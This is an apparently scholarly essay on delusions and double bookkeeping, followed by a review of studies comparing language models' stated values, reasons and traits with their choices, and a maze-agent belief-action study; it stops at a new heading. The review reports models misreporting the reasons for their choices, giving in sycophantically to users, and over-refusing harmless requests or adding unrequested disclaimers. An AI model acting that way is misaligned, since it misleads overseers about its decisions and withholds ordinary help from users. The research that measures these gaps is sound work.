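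He divides the mind into two levels, according to Noordhof. The lower level contains desires of various strengths and credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The upper level contains acceptances and adopted goals, which people use in conscious reasoning. The lower level controls the upper one. A person keeps a policy of treating a claim as true because they are confident, usually without realizing it, that acting on the policy will have desirable results.

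Some acceptances are also beliefs. Someone who believes a claim in this "flat-out" sense uses it as a premise whenever it seems relevant, unless they forget it or, like the lawyer in court, have another policy that overrides it. On the anti-doxastic version of Frankish's account, a patient with a delusion follows a more restricted policy. For example, the CIA patient might have had a credence of only 0.01 that anybody was outside, but treated the agents as real when he talked to people. Dutta also separates what people defend from what they act on, but puts a genuine belief in each of the two compartments.

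This view makes a more definite prediction about action than Egan's. It predicts that patients will act on a delusion when the policy applies and set it aside when acting would threaten something they want more. A man with the Capgras delusion might call the police about the impostor but go on living with her, because he wants to keep his home and stay close to the rest of his family.

The man at the kiosk does not fit this pattern, since he would have missed only an ice cream by staying indoors. Patients who give up jobs and families because of their delusions do not fit it either. Frankish could say that the man's policy covered only conversation, but he would then need to explain why it was so narrow. The interviews by Buchanan and colleagues are also a problem for his view, because patients hardly ever explained away an objection to their delusion, whereas a lawyer who accepts that her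 client is innocent can easily explain away the prosecution's evidence.

Noordhof mainly objects that most patients have no evident motive for such a policy. The lawyer's motive is her job, but it is unclear why anyone would adopt a policy of treating themselves as dead. Frankish thinks the answer lies in the individual patient's motivation. This is plausible for someone who denies being paralyzed after a stroke, since they have good reason to wish they weren't. It is much less plausible for the Capgras and Cotard delusions, which are often distressing. The obvious explanation is that these patients adopt the policy because they take the claim to be true, but that would mean they believe it.

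Richard Dub tries to fill this gap with feelings. In the Capgras delusion, for example, a man's wife feels unfamiliar to him, and he experiences this feeling as evidence that she is an impostor. This feeling sustains his acceptance of the idea even though he never adjusts his other beliefs to fit. Dub compares this acceptance to a temporary simulated belief, which lets us respond quickly to an alarm without rethinking everything we know. Noordhof asks why the man says that his wife *is* an impostor, and not just that she feels strange to him.

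Dub also holds that people stop being deluded once they come to believe their delusion. This is hard to accept, because if the man who looked for batteries in his stepfather's head believed they were there, Dub would have to say he had no delusion about them.

### In-between belief

*Mad Belief?* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) starts with an imaginary woman, Daiyu, who supposedly believes that most pearls are white. Yet she says that most pearls are black, and she would never suggest pearls to a friend who wanted white jewelry. The only effects of her supposed belief are that she flushes on one side when she talks on the telephone and says "seventeen" when asked to pick a number from one to twenty. Schwitzgebel concludes that she does not believe that most pearls are white at all, because a state is a belief only if it has roughly the effects of one.

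We can then imagine a series of people between Daiyu and an ordinary believer, each with slightly more of the usual effects of belief, and no obvious point at which belief begins. Schwitzgebel infers that "believes" is a vague word, like "tall". If a man is five feet eleven, it may be misleading to say that he is tall or that he isn't, and better to give his height. An in-between belief is a state with some of the dispositions typical of believing a claim but not others, so neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is accurate. Schwitzgebel thinks that at least some delusions may be in-between beliefs.

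Being in between is different from being unsure. Porcher (2015), in *Can Dispositionalism About Belief Vindicate Doxasticism About Delusion?*, retells Schwitzgebel's example of a churchgoer who has all the marks of believing in God in some moods and settings, and none in others. Giving him a credence of 0.7 would be misleading, because it would suggest that he is always fairly confident, when he is disposed to speak confidently on one side in some situations and on the other side in others. Many of the Copenhagen patients likewise reported certainty about two realities and showed no sign of moderate confidence in either.

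A delusion is not a new kind of mental state, such as bimagination, either. In *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, Tumulty (2011) compares a patient to someone who can't quite carry the tune of "Tea for Two". We don't have to find another song that the singer is managing to sing, or another kind of mental state that the patient is in.

On this account, the disposition to assert the delusion is one of the dispositions the patient has. Schwitzgebel argues that it is not enough for belief by itself. His example is Juliet, a psychological researcher who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent. Her own research seems to her to prove it, but she is surprised when a Black person says something smart. Schwitzgebel thinks we care about beliefs because they shape how people act, react and think in general, and speech is only one part of that. If Rose and colleagues are right that people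 usually give repeated assertion more weight than conduct, his verdict on Juliet conflicts with how most people judge such cases.

Currie and his colleagues argue that people with delusions break norms that are essential to believing. Wilkinson (2014) replies that only the norms about a belief's effects (the "downstream" norms) are essential, not those about its origins (the "upstream" norms). However, Wilkinson adds that some patients seem to break the downstream norms too. If only the downstream norms are essential, a delusion's effects are better evidence of what kind of state it is than its origins are, which is also Schwitzgebel's view.

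Bortolotti rejects this "sliding scale" because it makes it hard to tell whether a patient is acting intentionally, which complicates ethical and policy questions. Schwitzgebel answers that those questions are complicated for many patients, so an account that made them simple would be misleading. He also quotes a passage late in Bortolotti's book where she writes that endorsing a delusion comes in degrees, which he considers close to his own position.

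A more serious complaint concerns explanation and prediction. Bortolotti and Miyazono argue that ascribing a delusion often serves the same purpose as ascribing a belief, because it helps others predict and understand what the person does. A nurse who hears that a patient believes his food is poisoned can expect him to refuse it, but she does not know what to expect if she hears only that he is somewhere in between believing and not believing it.

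This is a fair criticism of the label alone, but Schwitzgebel recommends giving a fuller description. Suppose the nurse hears that the patient tells every visitor the food is poisoned but has eaten every meal for a month. She can then predict quite well whether he will eat dinner tomorrow, and better than if a colleague had told her only that he believes the food is poisoned. Similarly, a man's height in inches is a better guide to whether he will fit through a doorway than the word "tall".

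The description is less helpful for explaining the patient's behavior, because the nurse learns from it what he does but not why. Noordhof thinks we understand people better if we ascribe a belief to them and look for something that stops them from acting on it. Juliet might believe that the races are equal but have emotional reactions that do not match, or she might hide a prejudice to keep her liberal friends' good opinion. Either would explain her behavior, and we could find out which is correct. But nobody has identified an obstacle that would explain the CIA patient's trip to the kiosk, so the doxasticist has no explanation for it either.

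Tumulty suggests a more useful way to tell believers from people in an in-between state. When someone points out that our words and conduct don't match, we usually defend the belief, change our mind or act differently. Even a bad defense counts as an attempt to put things right, and Tumulty includes the students Bortolotti describes, who fail a reasoning test and then complain that it is unrealistic. Someone who sees no need to respond is much less likely to have a belief that will guide their later actions.

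The interviews by Buchanan and colleagues allow a rough test. Tumulty would expect a believer who hears an objection to become less sure or explain it away. Of the 23 patients who had acted on their delusions, 13 did one or the other, compared with eight of the 56 less active patients. The patients who acted therefore seem to have been more like believers in how they responded to objections too, as we would expect if some people are closer to full belief than others.

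This support is weak because the difference did not persist when interviewers repeated the questions. Some patients also dismissed the objection as irrelevant, which could be a way of defending the delusion, much like the students' complaint about the test.

### Empty speech acts

The most radical view is that of the psychiatrist German Berrios, who calls delusions "empty speech-acts that disguise themselves as beliefs" and denies that they refer to the world or to the person who utters them. On this view, a patient who says "I am dead" is not expressing the thought that she is dead. Berrios argues that patients cannot coherently discuss what they mean by such statements or what would follow from them. The view has some appeal in the case of a patient who maintained that he was in Boston and Paris at the same time.

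If delusions have no content, as Berrios claims, patients have nothing to act on, which is a simple explanation of their inaction. His account of why they make delusional statements is much weaker. Patients seem to mean what they say, and he has to treat this as an illusion.

Some patients can discuss their delusions well. Andrew Young and Kate Leafhead interviewed a woman known as JK, who said that she was dead. When asked, she said she could feel her heart beat and could feel hot or cold. When they suggested that this was evidence that she was alive, she answered that she had these feelings even though she was dead, so they could not be evidence of being alive. Her reply was stubborn, but it followed from her claim that she was dead, and she could not have drawn that inference if the claim had no content.

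The writer Esmé Weijun Wang, whose account of her Cotard delusion Porcher quotes at length, also acted on the delusion's content. One morning before sunrise, crying with joy, she woke her husband to tell him that they and their dog were dead and that she had a second chance. She concluded that she was in an afterlife because she had not been compassionate enough while alive, so she tried to be kinder and was even sweet to telemarketers.

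Berrios could limit his claim to patients who cannot explain what they mean. This narrower claim would be more plausible, but it would leave out the typical cases of double bookkeeping. "CIA agents are waiting outside to kill me" is a clear statement, and the puzzle about the man at the kiosk arises only because we understand it.

### Does double bookkeeping feel like believing?

Porcher bases an argument on how believing feels, not on what patients do. The premises are that believing a claim feels a certain way and that double bookkeeping feels quite different. Porcher concludes that people do not believe their delusions, at least when they experience double bookkeeping.

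The evidence comes from how patients describe their experiences. One says that there are two worlds, and that in this unreal one "all other humans are extras". Schreber warns his readers that he will have to speak "in images and similes", which may be only approximately right. Porcher points out that patients often use phrases such as "kind of" and "it's like", which the psychologist Russell Hurlburt calls *subjunctifiers*. A speaker who uses them signals that we should not take the words as a straightforward description of an experience. People rarely talk this way about ordinary beliefs, such as where they left the car.

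The first premise is doubtful. People keep their beliefs while they are asleep or thinking about something else, so most beliefs do not feel like anything most of the time. Porcher would have to restrict the argument to beliefs that a person is considering.

Hedging is also weak evidence against belief, because people hedge when an experience is hard to describe. A man whose wife has just died may say it is like a bad dream, and nobody infers that he does not believe she is dead. Schreber struggled to describe the "rays" he thought were acting on his nerves, but he called his delusional system an unshakeable certainty. He seems to have had trouble putting his experience into words without doubting what it revealed to him.

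Experience and conduct can also give conflicting evidence of belief. Judging by experience, the patient who half doubted their own ideas about microwaves did not fully believe them, but they acted as if they did. Clutton, who appeals to experience to *defend* doxasticism, holds that believing something is being disposed to assent to it mentally whenever one considers it, and many patients would meet that condition.

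Porcher's argument therefore probably holds for some patients but not others. He concludes more broadly from these reports that the everyday vocabulary of believing and imagining may be wrong for describing what patients go through.

### Is it the wrong question?

In his 2018 chapter, Porcher argues that a science of delusion should stop asking whether delusions are beliefs. He suspects, as Bayne did, that doxasticists and their opponents disagree only about how to use the word "belief". He borrows a test from Dub, which is to try to state the disagreement without the disputed word. Two people who argue over whether a cucumber is a fruit will find that they agree about cucumbers and differ only over how to use "fruit".

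Porcher also thinks that the answer would explain very little. Even if we decided whether Schreber believed, imagined or bimagined his transformation into a woman, we would still not know what caused his experiences or why he interpreted them as he did. The philosopher Philip Gerrans agrees. He follows Dominic Murphy, who recommends first finding out how the mind works and then asking which of its breakdowns matter to us. Murphy expects a full explanation to draw on several levels, from molecular biology to patients' experience and their social lives, but Porcher sees no place for "belief" in the causal part of that explanation.

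A doxasticist can reply that treating delusions as beliefs has already been useful in research. Bortolotti and Miyazono describe studies of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Like people with the Capgras delusion, these people lack the usual bodily response to familiar faces, but they do not develop the delusion. Many researchers concluded that the delusion must have a second cause, and they have looked for it in how patients form beliefs or why they fail to give them up. Porcher could restate the researchers' question as one about why a thought persists, but they arrived at it by treating the delusion as a belief.

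López-Silva and colleagues say the answer matters in practice for more than the choice of therapy, because whether we can understand patients in terms of beliefs and desires affects whether we regard them as responsible for their actions and able to consent to treatment. Porcher accepts that people will go on talking about beliefs in therapy and in court, where they can hardly avoid it.

Bortolotti offers a modest defense of the view that delusions are beliefs. She admits that the everyday notion of belief needs revision, but argues that the notions of imagining, acceptance and alternative realities do too. With Miyazono, she also warns that a stricter use of "belief" would leave healthy people with far fewer beliefs than we thought.

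Dub's test gives a mixed result for the CIA patient. Someone who calls his state a malfunctioning belief and someone who calls it an in-between belief might agree on every fact about him, so their dispute could well be about words. Porcher is right that the label settles little, but other accounts differ in more than the label. Without using the word "belief", we can ask whether the patient expected to meet anyone dangerous on the way to the kiosk, or whether he had lost track of having produced the thought himself. Someone who thinks he fully expected to meet the agents but did not care whether he lived would answer these questions differently from Frankish and Currie.

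### What each account predicts

The table shows the conduct we should expect on each account, with ordinary belief included for comparison. Some entries are inferences, because the philosophers rarely state predictions in this form. Acting on a delusion is high-stakes here if the patient would lose something valuable by doing so, such as a home or a marriage. The man at the kiosk did not act on his delusion although it would have been easy, whereas the man who killed his stepfather acted despite extremely high stakes. None of the accounts with a definite prediction fits both men, which is some reason to think that delusions are not all the same kind of state.

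| Account | When action is easy | When action is costly | When someone challenges the delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belief | Acts on it | Acts if enough is at stake | Defends it or has doubts |
| Imagining that the patient mistakes for a belief | Does little, but may be upset | Does nothing | Insists that he believes it and ignores contradictions |
| Bimagination | Sometimes acts | No definite prediction | No definite prediction |
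| Acceptance | Acts wherever the policy applies | Sets the policy aside | Defends the claim, as a lawyer would |
| In-between belief | Depends on the patient's particular dispositions | Depends on the patient's particular dispositions | Often makes no attempt to resolve the mismatch |
| Empty speech act | Does nothing that fits the words | Does nothing that fits the words | Cannot explain coherently what he means |

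## Do language models choose in line with what they say matters to them?

The man who says that the nurses are poisoning him makes a factual claim, then acts as if it were false. Researchers have looked for a similar mismatch in language models, mostly by asking a model which values it holds, what decided a choice, or what its personality is like, and comparing the answer with the option it picks in a described situation. These studies concern values, reasons and traits, so they can't show whether a model acts on its factual claims. A mismatch between stated values and choices is also less puzzling than the man's behavior, because people often fall short of values they sincerely hold.

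### Stated values and chosen actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked language models about 56 values, such as loyalty, equality and social power, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of universal human values. They placed each value in 132 settings by combining 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion. For each value in each setting, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

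Shen and colleagues report results for seven models, although parts of the paper list six. Each model rated how far it agreed with a value in one task and chose between two actions in another. They put each question in eight wordings and averaged the answers.

In one mismatch, about work in India, a model disagreed with valuing social power but then chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and holding everyone to a timeline. Shen and colleagues think this could threaten people's autonomy, but many managers do these things without caring much about power.

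The main measure was an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo the lowest, at 0.179. These scores understate how consistent the models were, because they count a match only when a model disagrees with a value and then picks the action that goes against it. The models agreed with most of the values, and the score doesn't count the cases where they then picked the action that expressed the value. Depending on the model, 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 pairs of answers were mismatched, with GPT-3.5-turbo at 19 percent.

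The simple count also has to be compared with chance. If a model agreed three-quarters of the time in each task, with no connection between the two, its answers would still match in five cases out of eight. The models' answers matched clearly more often than that. Some of the remaining mismatches may come from badly written actions, since the 27 people who checked a sample judged only 88 percent of the actions correct.

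People show this gap too. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 55 Americans a standard 40-item values questionnaire, then asked them to choose between actions in situations taken from Reddit. They kept the results of the 47 people who passed enough attention checks. In one situation, a parent learns that an ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old to play on a bouncy castle at a new girlfriend's house, despite an agreement to discuss such introductions first. The options include insisting on being consulted in future, proposing a meeting to revisit the agreement, and reminding the ex-partner of family traditions. Each option expresses a different one of Schwartz's ten broad values.

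The questionnaire scores correlated with the choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People also showed a gap between stated values and choices, so the gap alone does not distinguish models from them. Both figures are imprecise because each compares only ten pairs of value scores, and a correlation from ten pairs must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. We cannot tell from these data whether models are more or less consistent than people.

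The models' choices were also almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or higher between every pair of models. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, yet the average person's choices correlated at 0.99 with the average model's. One explanation is that some options are better advice. Proposing a meeting, for example, is a sensible response to many family disputes, whatever one's values. If so, the choices partly reflect which advice is sensible, and we shouldn't expect them to follow the questionnaire answers closely.

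Huang and colleagues also told four models to pick the option that best fitted a named value, and the models succeeded 88.7 percent of the time on average. When told to answer as a person who strongly held that value, the models picked that option less often. The largest drop was 6.6 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the value of achievement. Huang and colleagues interpret this as showing that models recognize values better than they enact them. It could equally be good role-play, since a person who cares about achievement does not always choose the most ambitious option.

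### The reason a model gives

A model may also be wrong about why it chose as it did. To test this, Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In the drug version, the attributes are efficacy, safety, durability and adherence. The model must choose the drug that would most improve a patient's outcome over five years, then name the single most important attribute for that choice.

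Freedman and Toni first collected a model's answers to 400 problems. They presented each problem in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and swapped the labels A and B, and ran each version three times. They then fitted a formula to the resulting 4,800 choices:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A. Each d is the difference between the two options on one attribute, counting low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. Each b is a weight for how strongly a difference on that attribute affects the model's choices, and is estimated from those choices. b₀ allows for a general leaning towards A or B.

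Suppose a model has to choose between the two drugs below. The weights are invented, but they follow the order that Freedman and Toni inferred for GPT-5-mini.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference (d) | Weight (b) | Contribution (b × d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Medium | +1 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Safety | High | Low | +2 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Durability | Low | High | −2 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
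| Adherence | Low | Medium | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to 1.4. With no general leaning towards either label, this gives drug A a probability of about 80 percent, so the formula predicts A.

If the model chooses A, the formula identifies safety as the deciding attribute, because safety contributes most towards A. Efficacy has a larger weight, but the drugs differ less on it. The answer "A. Safety" would therefore count as a match and "A. Efficacy" as a mismatch. If the model unexpectedly chose B, the deciding attribute would be durability, which contributes most towards B.

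Freedman and Toni tested four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B) on choices about drugs, public policies and software. They ran each model in two settings, one with more reasoning before the answer. The models' choices were fairly systematic, since the formula predicted 80.4 percent of them on new problems, compared with 69.2 percent for a rule that gave every attribute equal weight. But the attribute a model named matched the inferred one only 61.0 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 37 percent for GPT-5-nano on software to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini on policies in the setting with more reasoning.

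The 61 percent match rate is less impressive than it may sound with four attributes, because in many of the problems only one attribute favors the chosen option, and naming that attribute guarantees a match. If Freedman and Toni drew the levels evenly, a model that named a favorable attribute at random would match roughly two-thirds of the time. In that case, the models must sometimes have named an attribute on which their chosen option was equal or worse.

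But the models were not naming attributes arbitrarily. When Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in at most 0.3 percent of cases.

In some mismatches, two attributes contribute almost equally, so it matters little which one the model names. Mismatches made up 42 percent of answers in the quarter of cases where the leading attribute was least clear, compared with 11 percent where it was clearest.

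The formula could also misidentify the attribute that decided a choice, so Freedman and Toni tested it by deleting attributes from the descriptions in 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one the formula inferred. Deleting the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2 percent of cases, and deleting the named one changed it in 36.0 percent. This is the best evidence in the study that the models often misreport their reasons, because it involves changing the choice rather than just predicting it. The named attribute also had some influence, although some choices might have changed without any deletion, since the models' choices agreed only about 73 percent of the time across reordered and repeated runs of the same problem.

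The comparison with delusion is loose because the order of events differs. A patient asserts a delusion and then acts in a way that doesn't fit it. In this experiment, the answer format puts the choice before the reason, so unless the model has reasoned beforehand, the stated reason comes too late to guide the choice. A wrong answer therefore shows that the model explains its choice poorly, not that it ignored a conviction it had already stated.

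### Self-described personality

Personality questionnaires have produced some of the largest gaps between what models say and what they do. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard tests of traits such as agreeableness and self-control, then tasks adapted from psychology experiments. One task measured risk-taking in a card game. Another measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed.

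Only about 24 percent of the associations between traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on its sycophancy.

Broad traits only weakly predict particular actions in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Most of the same team therefore tried more specific questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about the behavior they were about to measure, for example whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this particular game. The task then followed either in the same conversation or in a new one with no record of the answers. The table shows how well the answers predicted behavior.

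| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Giving in to the user's opinion | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Sorting words without stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the average for the first three behaviors was 0.40, close to what researchers find when they ask people about their intentions. The broad personality questions still predicted nothing. A poor questionnaire can therefore make a model look much less consistent than it is.

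For sycophancy, however, the relationship disappeared in separate conversations. How readily a model gave in after the questionnaire was unrelated to how readily it gave in without one. This suggests that answering the questions changed the behavior. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, showed a reliable positive relationship overall when the conversations were separate.

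The last row shows the clearest mismatch between what models said and what they did. The more strongly a model stated an intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was, in both arrangements. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern.

Another possibility is that questionnaires designed for people miss how models differ from each other. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' responses to ordinary prompts. The models' self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded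 than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded.

The best result was 0.40, for wordiness, though with 25 models even that could be chance. The raters' ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of three other language models, so the raters were not guessing.

Human vocabulary therefore doesn't explain the whole problem, but the use of questionnaires still might. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated. If two sets of questions about the same tendency disagree, their failure to predict behavior is not surprising.

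In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched statements and choices more closely by turning questionnaire statements about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotions into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice. Twenty-five models answered in their own words. The models often endorsed thinking before acting, then recommended the impulsive option. A badly matched questionnaire is less likely to explain this inconsistency. Still, someone can favor caution in general and think that a particular situation calls for quick action, and the researchers had told the models to commit to one option.

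### Answers that change with the question

A model can only fail to live up to its stated values if it states roughly the same values each time. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether three small models were consistent in their moral statements. They wrote four moral scenarios and framed each in three ways for each of three ethical theories: deontology (duties), utilitarianism (outcomes) and virtue ethics (character). They translated the 108 responses into formal logic, with help from another language model, and checked pairs of them for contradictions.

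The highest reported contradiction rate, 78 percent, represents seven of nine pairs, all about one scenario under one theory. Across scenarios, the reported rates average about 25 percent for deontology, 19 percent for utilitarianism and 8 percent for virtue ethics.

Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. In the worst scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child comforts her by saying he is at the grocery store. One version of the question describes this lie as a violation of a universal duty, while another describes telling the truth as a failure to protect a vulnerable person. Llama's answer to the first was that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and its answer to the second was that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict, although a thoughtful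 person could easily give both answers. The study shows that a model's moral emphasis can shift with the framing, but it does not test whether the model's choices follow its principles.

How consistent a model appears also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its ranking of the values correlated with its choices at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the questions about values, which left only its firmer preferences in the ranking. When models could give the same answers in the dilemmas, many declined to choose so often that their correlations fell close to zero or below.

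Reminding models of their stated values did not reliably bring their choices closer to those values. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before the dilemmas, many models followed the ranking less closely than they had without the reminder.

Models also tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire presents, even when two statements conflict, according to research cited in *ActTraitBench* (2026), a paper on testing models' personality. If a model endorses nearly everything, any choice it makes will seem to conflict with some of its stated values. Huang and colleagues found that questionnaire answers varied by 9.3 percent across differently worded instructions, while choices varied by 2.5 percent. When a model's choice conflicts with a stated value, the stated value may therefore be the less stable of the two.

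Finally, these studies mostly measure behavior by asking the model another question. A model that picks the sentence about delegating tasks has no team to manage, and its choice has no consequences. This is more like asking a patient what he would do if killers were waiting outside than watching him walk to the kiosk. Tests in which a model acts over several steps and has to deal with the results of its earlier actions are closer to the clinical cases.

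## Do language model agents act on the facts and rules they state?

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a language model agent navigate a small maze and compared each move with the model's apparent knowledge of the maze. They knew the best move from every position, so they could test whether a bad move came from getting the facts wrong or from failing to use them.

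### A maze with a key and a door

Okcu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model from OpenAI, through a maze 200 times and collected 3,194 decisions. The maze is a nine-by-nine text grid with 39 cells where the model can stand. A locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the model has to fetch a key first. At each step the model is given the whole grid and told whether it is carrying the key, but it is not shown its earlier moves. It writes out its reasoning and then moves left, right, up or down. If it moves towards a wall, it stays where it is.

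Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. A *reported belief* is the model's answer to a question about a fact, such as whether there is a wall to its left. A *decoded belief* is the output of a probe, a separately trained classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probes gave probabilities for where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers combined these into a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the maze.

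Whether a move makes sense also depends on the agent's aim. Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's values from its choices rather than assuming that its aim was to reach the goal as quickly as possible. They gave each state a value and adjusted the values until a preference for higher-valued states matched the model's moves as closely as possible.

### How the gap works

The belief-action gap is the expected value an agent loses by its action, compared with the best action given its estimated belief. Okcu and colleagues calculate it from decoded beliefs:

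gap = max over b of [Σ q(s) · V(s, b)] − Σ q(s) · V(s, a)

Here q(s) is the probability of state s under the decoded belief, and a is the action the agent took. V(s, a) is the inferred value of the state that action a leads to from s. Each sum runs over all possible states, and b stands for each of the four actions in turn.

Suppose there are only two possible states and two moves, with these invented values:

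| Move | Value in state 1 (probability 0.8) | Value in state 2 (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 |
| RIGHT | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 |

An agent that moves RIGHT has a gap of 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44. An agent that moves LEFT has a gap of zero, even if it turns out to be in state 2, where RIGHT would have been better. The gap therefore does not include losses from mistakes about the facts.

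Okcu and colleagues measure the loss from uncertainty separately. An agent that always knew its state could get a value of 1 every time, while the best it can do without knowing is 0.80, so the loss is 0.20. If we add the two figures, an agent that chooses RIGHT gets 0.64 less on average than one that knows its state and chooses well.

### Better moves from a vaguer picture

Okcu and colleagues also made the model choose moves without reasoning, to see what reasoning contributes. The average gap was 0.467 for these moves and 0.268 for moves chosen after reasoning. In states that were not in the probes' training data, the gap was also smaller with reasoning (0.199) than without it (0.316).

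The model acted better after reasoning, but the probes suggest that it represented its location less clearly. In states outside their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent afterwards. Their top prediction was within one cell of the correct one in 95.5 percent of cases before reasoning and 60.8 percent afterwards.

This does not necessarily mean that the model lost track of its position. The grid was still in its prompt, and by the end of its reasoning the activations may have reflected its next move more than its position. Okcu and colleagues compared the model's reported beliefs about neighboring walls with the beliefs decoded by probes in 15 states. The reports were all correct, while the probes got some of the walls wrong. A decoded belief can evidently be less accurate than what the model can report.

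The inferred values are a bigger weakness. They predicted only 29.2 percent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent afterwards, while random guessing among four moves would get 25 percent. If the values are a poor estimate of the model's preferences, many moves that fit its beliefs will seem to conflict with them. The gap could also have fallen partly because moves made after reasoning are easier to predict.

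Some evidence suggests that the moves themselves were disorderly. In a separate maze with four rooms, values fitted to the best available moves predicted 96.0 percent of those moves, while values fitted to the model's own moves predicted only 45.4 percent of its moves. The model also favoured RIGHT before it had done any reasoning. A habit like this would produce a gap between what the model states and what it does, even if the model ignored no particular belief.

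### Correct reports and bad moves

Okcu and colleagues next interrupted the model's reasoning at many points during 1,276 decisions and had it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, which typically happened about halfway through the reasoning.

For 46 of these decisions, they also asked six factual questions at the points where they interrupted. Four were about whether there was a wall on each side of the agent, one about the key and one about the door. If the model's choices got worse because it had lost track of these facts, its answers should have got worse at the same time.

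The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. In 161 of the changes, the model went from a best move to a worse one, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those 161.

In some of the 66 cases, the model may have made an ordinary planning error rather than acted against what it knew. An agent can know where the nearest walls are, and that it doesn't have the key, and still take the wrong corridor because it has misjudged which one leads to the key. In the other 95 cases, the model gave at least one wrong answer, so factual mistakes may also have contributed to many of the bad choices.

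Three cases are harder to explain as bad planning. In each, the agent moved straight into a wall, and the model correctly reported the wall when the researchers asked about that direction. Knowing about the wall should have been enough to rule out the move. The three cases come from 13 decisions that the researchers picked mainly to examine failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

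The reports also came from separate runs, in which the researchers gave the model the same grid, with some or none of its original reasoning, and asked it about the wall. The cases therefore show that the model could identify the wall when a question drew attention to it, not that an agent said there was a wall on its left and then went left. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that a separate question may bring out information the model did not use in its original decision, so they leave the reports out of the gap.

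### Editing the reasoning and the activations

To find out what controls the agent's moves, Okcu and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written in one situation and inserted it after the prompt for another. The model then gave a probability of 60 to 67 percent to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and only 13 to 17 percent to the move it had originally made in response to that prompt.

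The researchers could also change the model's preferred move by adding one sentence stating that its second choice was the correct move. This worked every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

What the model writes before acting therefore strongly influences its action. In the three wall cases, the agent might have stopped if its own reasoning had explicitly mentioned the wall. But the added sentences were about which move was correct, and a statement about the maze might have had less effect. A more direct test would be to add a false claim that there is a wall on one side and see whether the agent avoids that side.

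Most edits to the activations had little effect. Okcu and colleagues added a pattern associated with a particular move to the activations for the last few words of reasoning, but this produced the intended move in only 3.6 percent of cases, no better than a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations for up to 12 tokens (words or parts of words) with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases. They note that the information could still affect the action in some way that these edits missed.

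### Games with known payoffs

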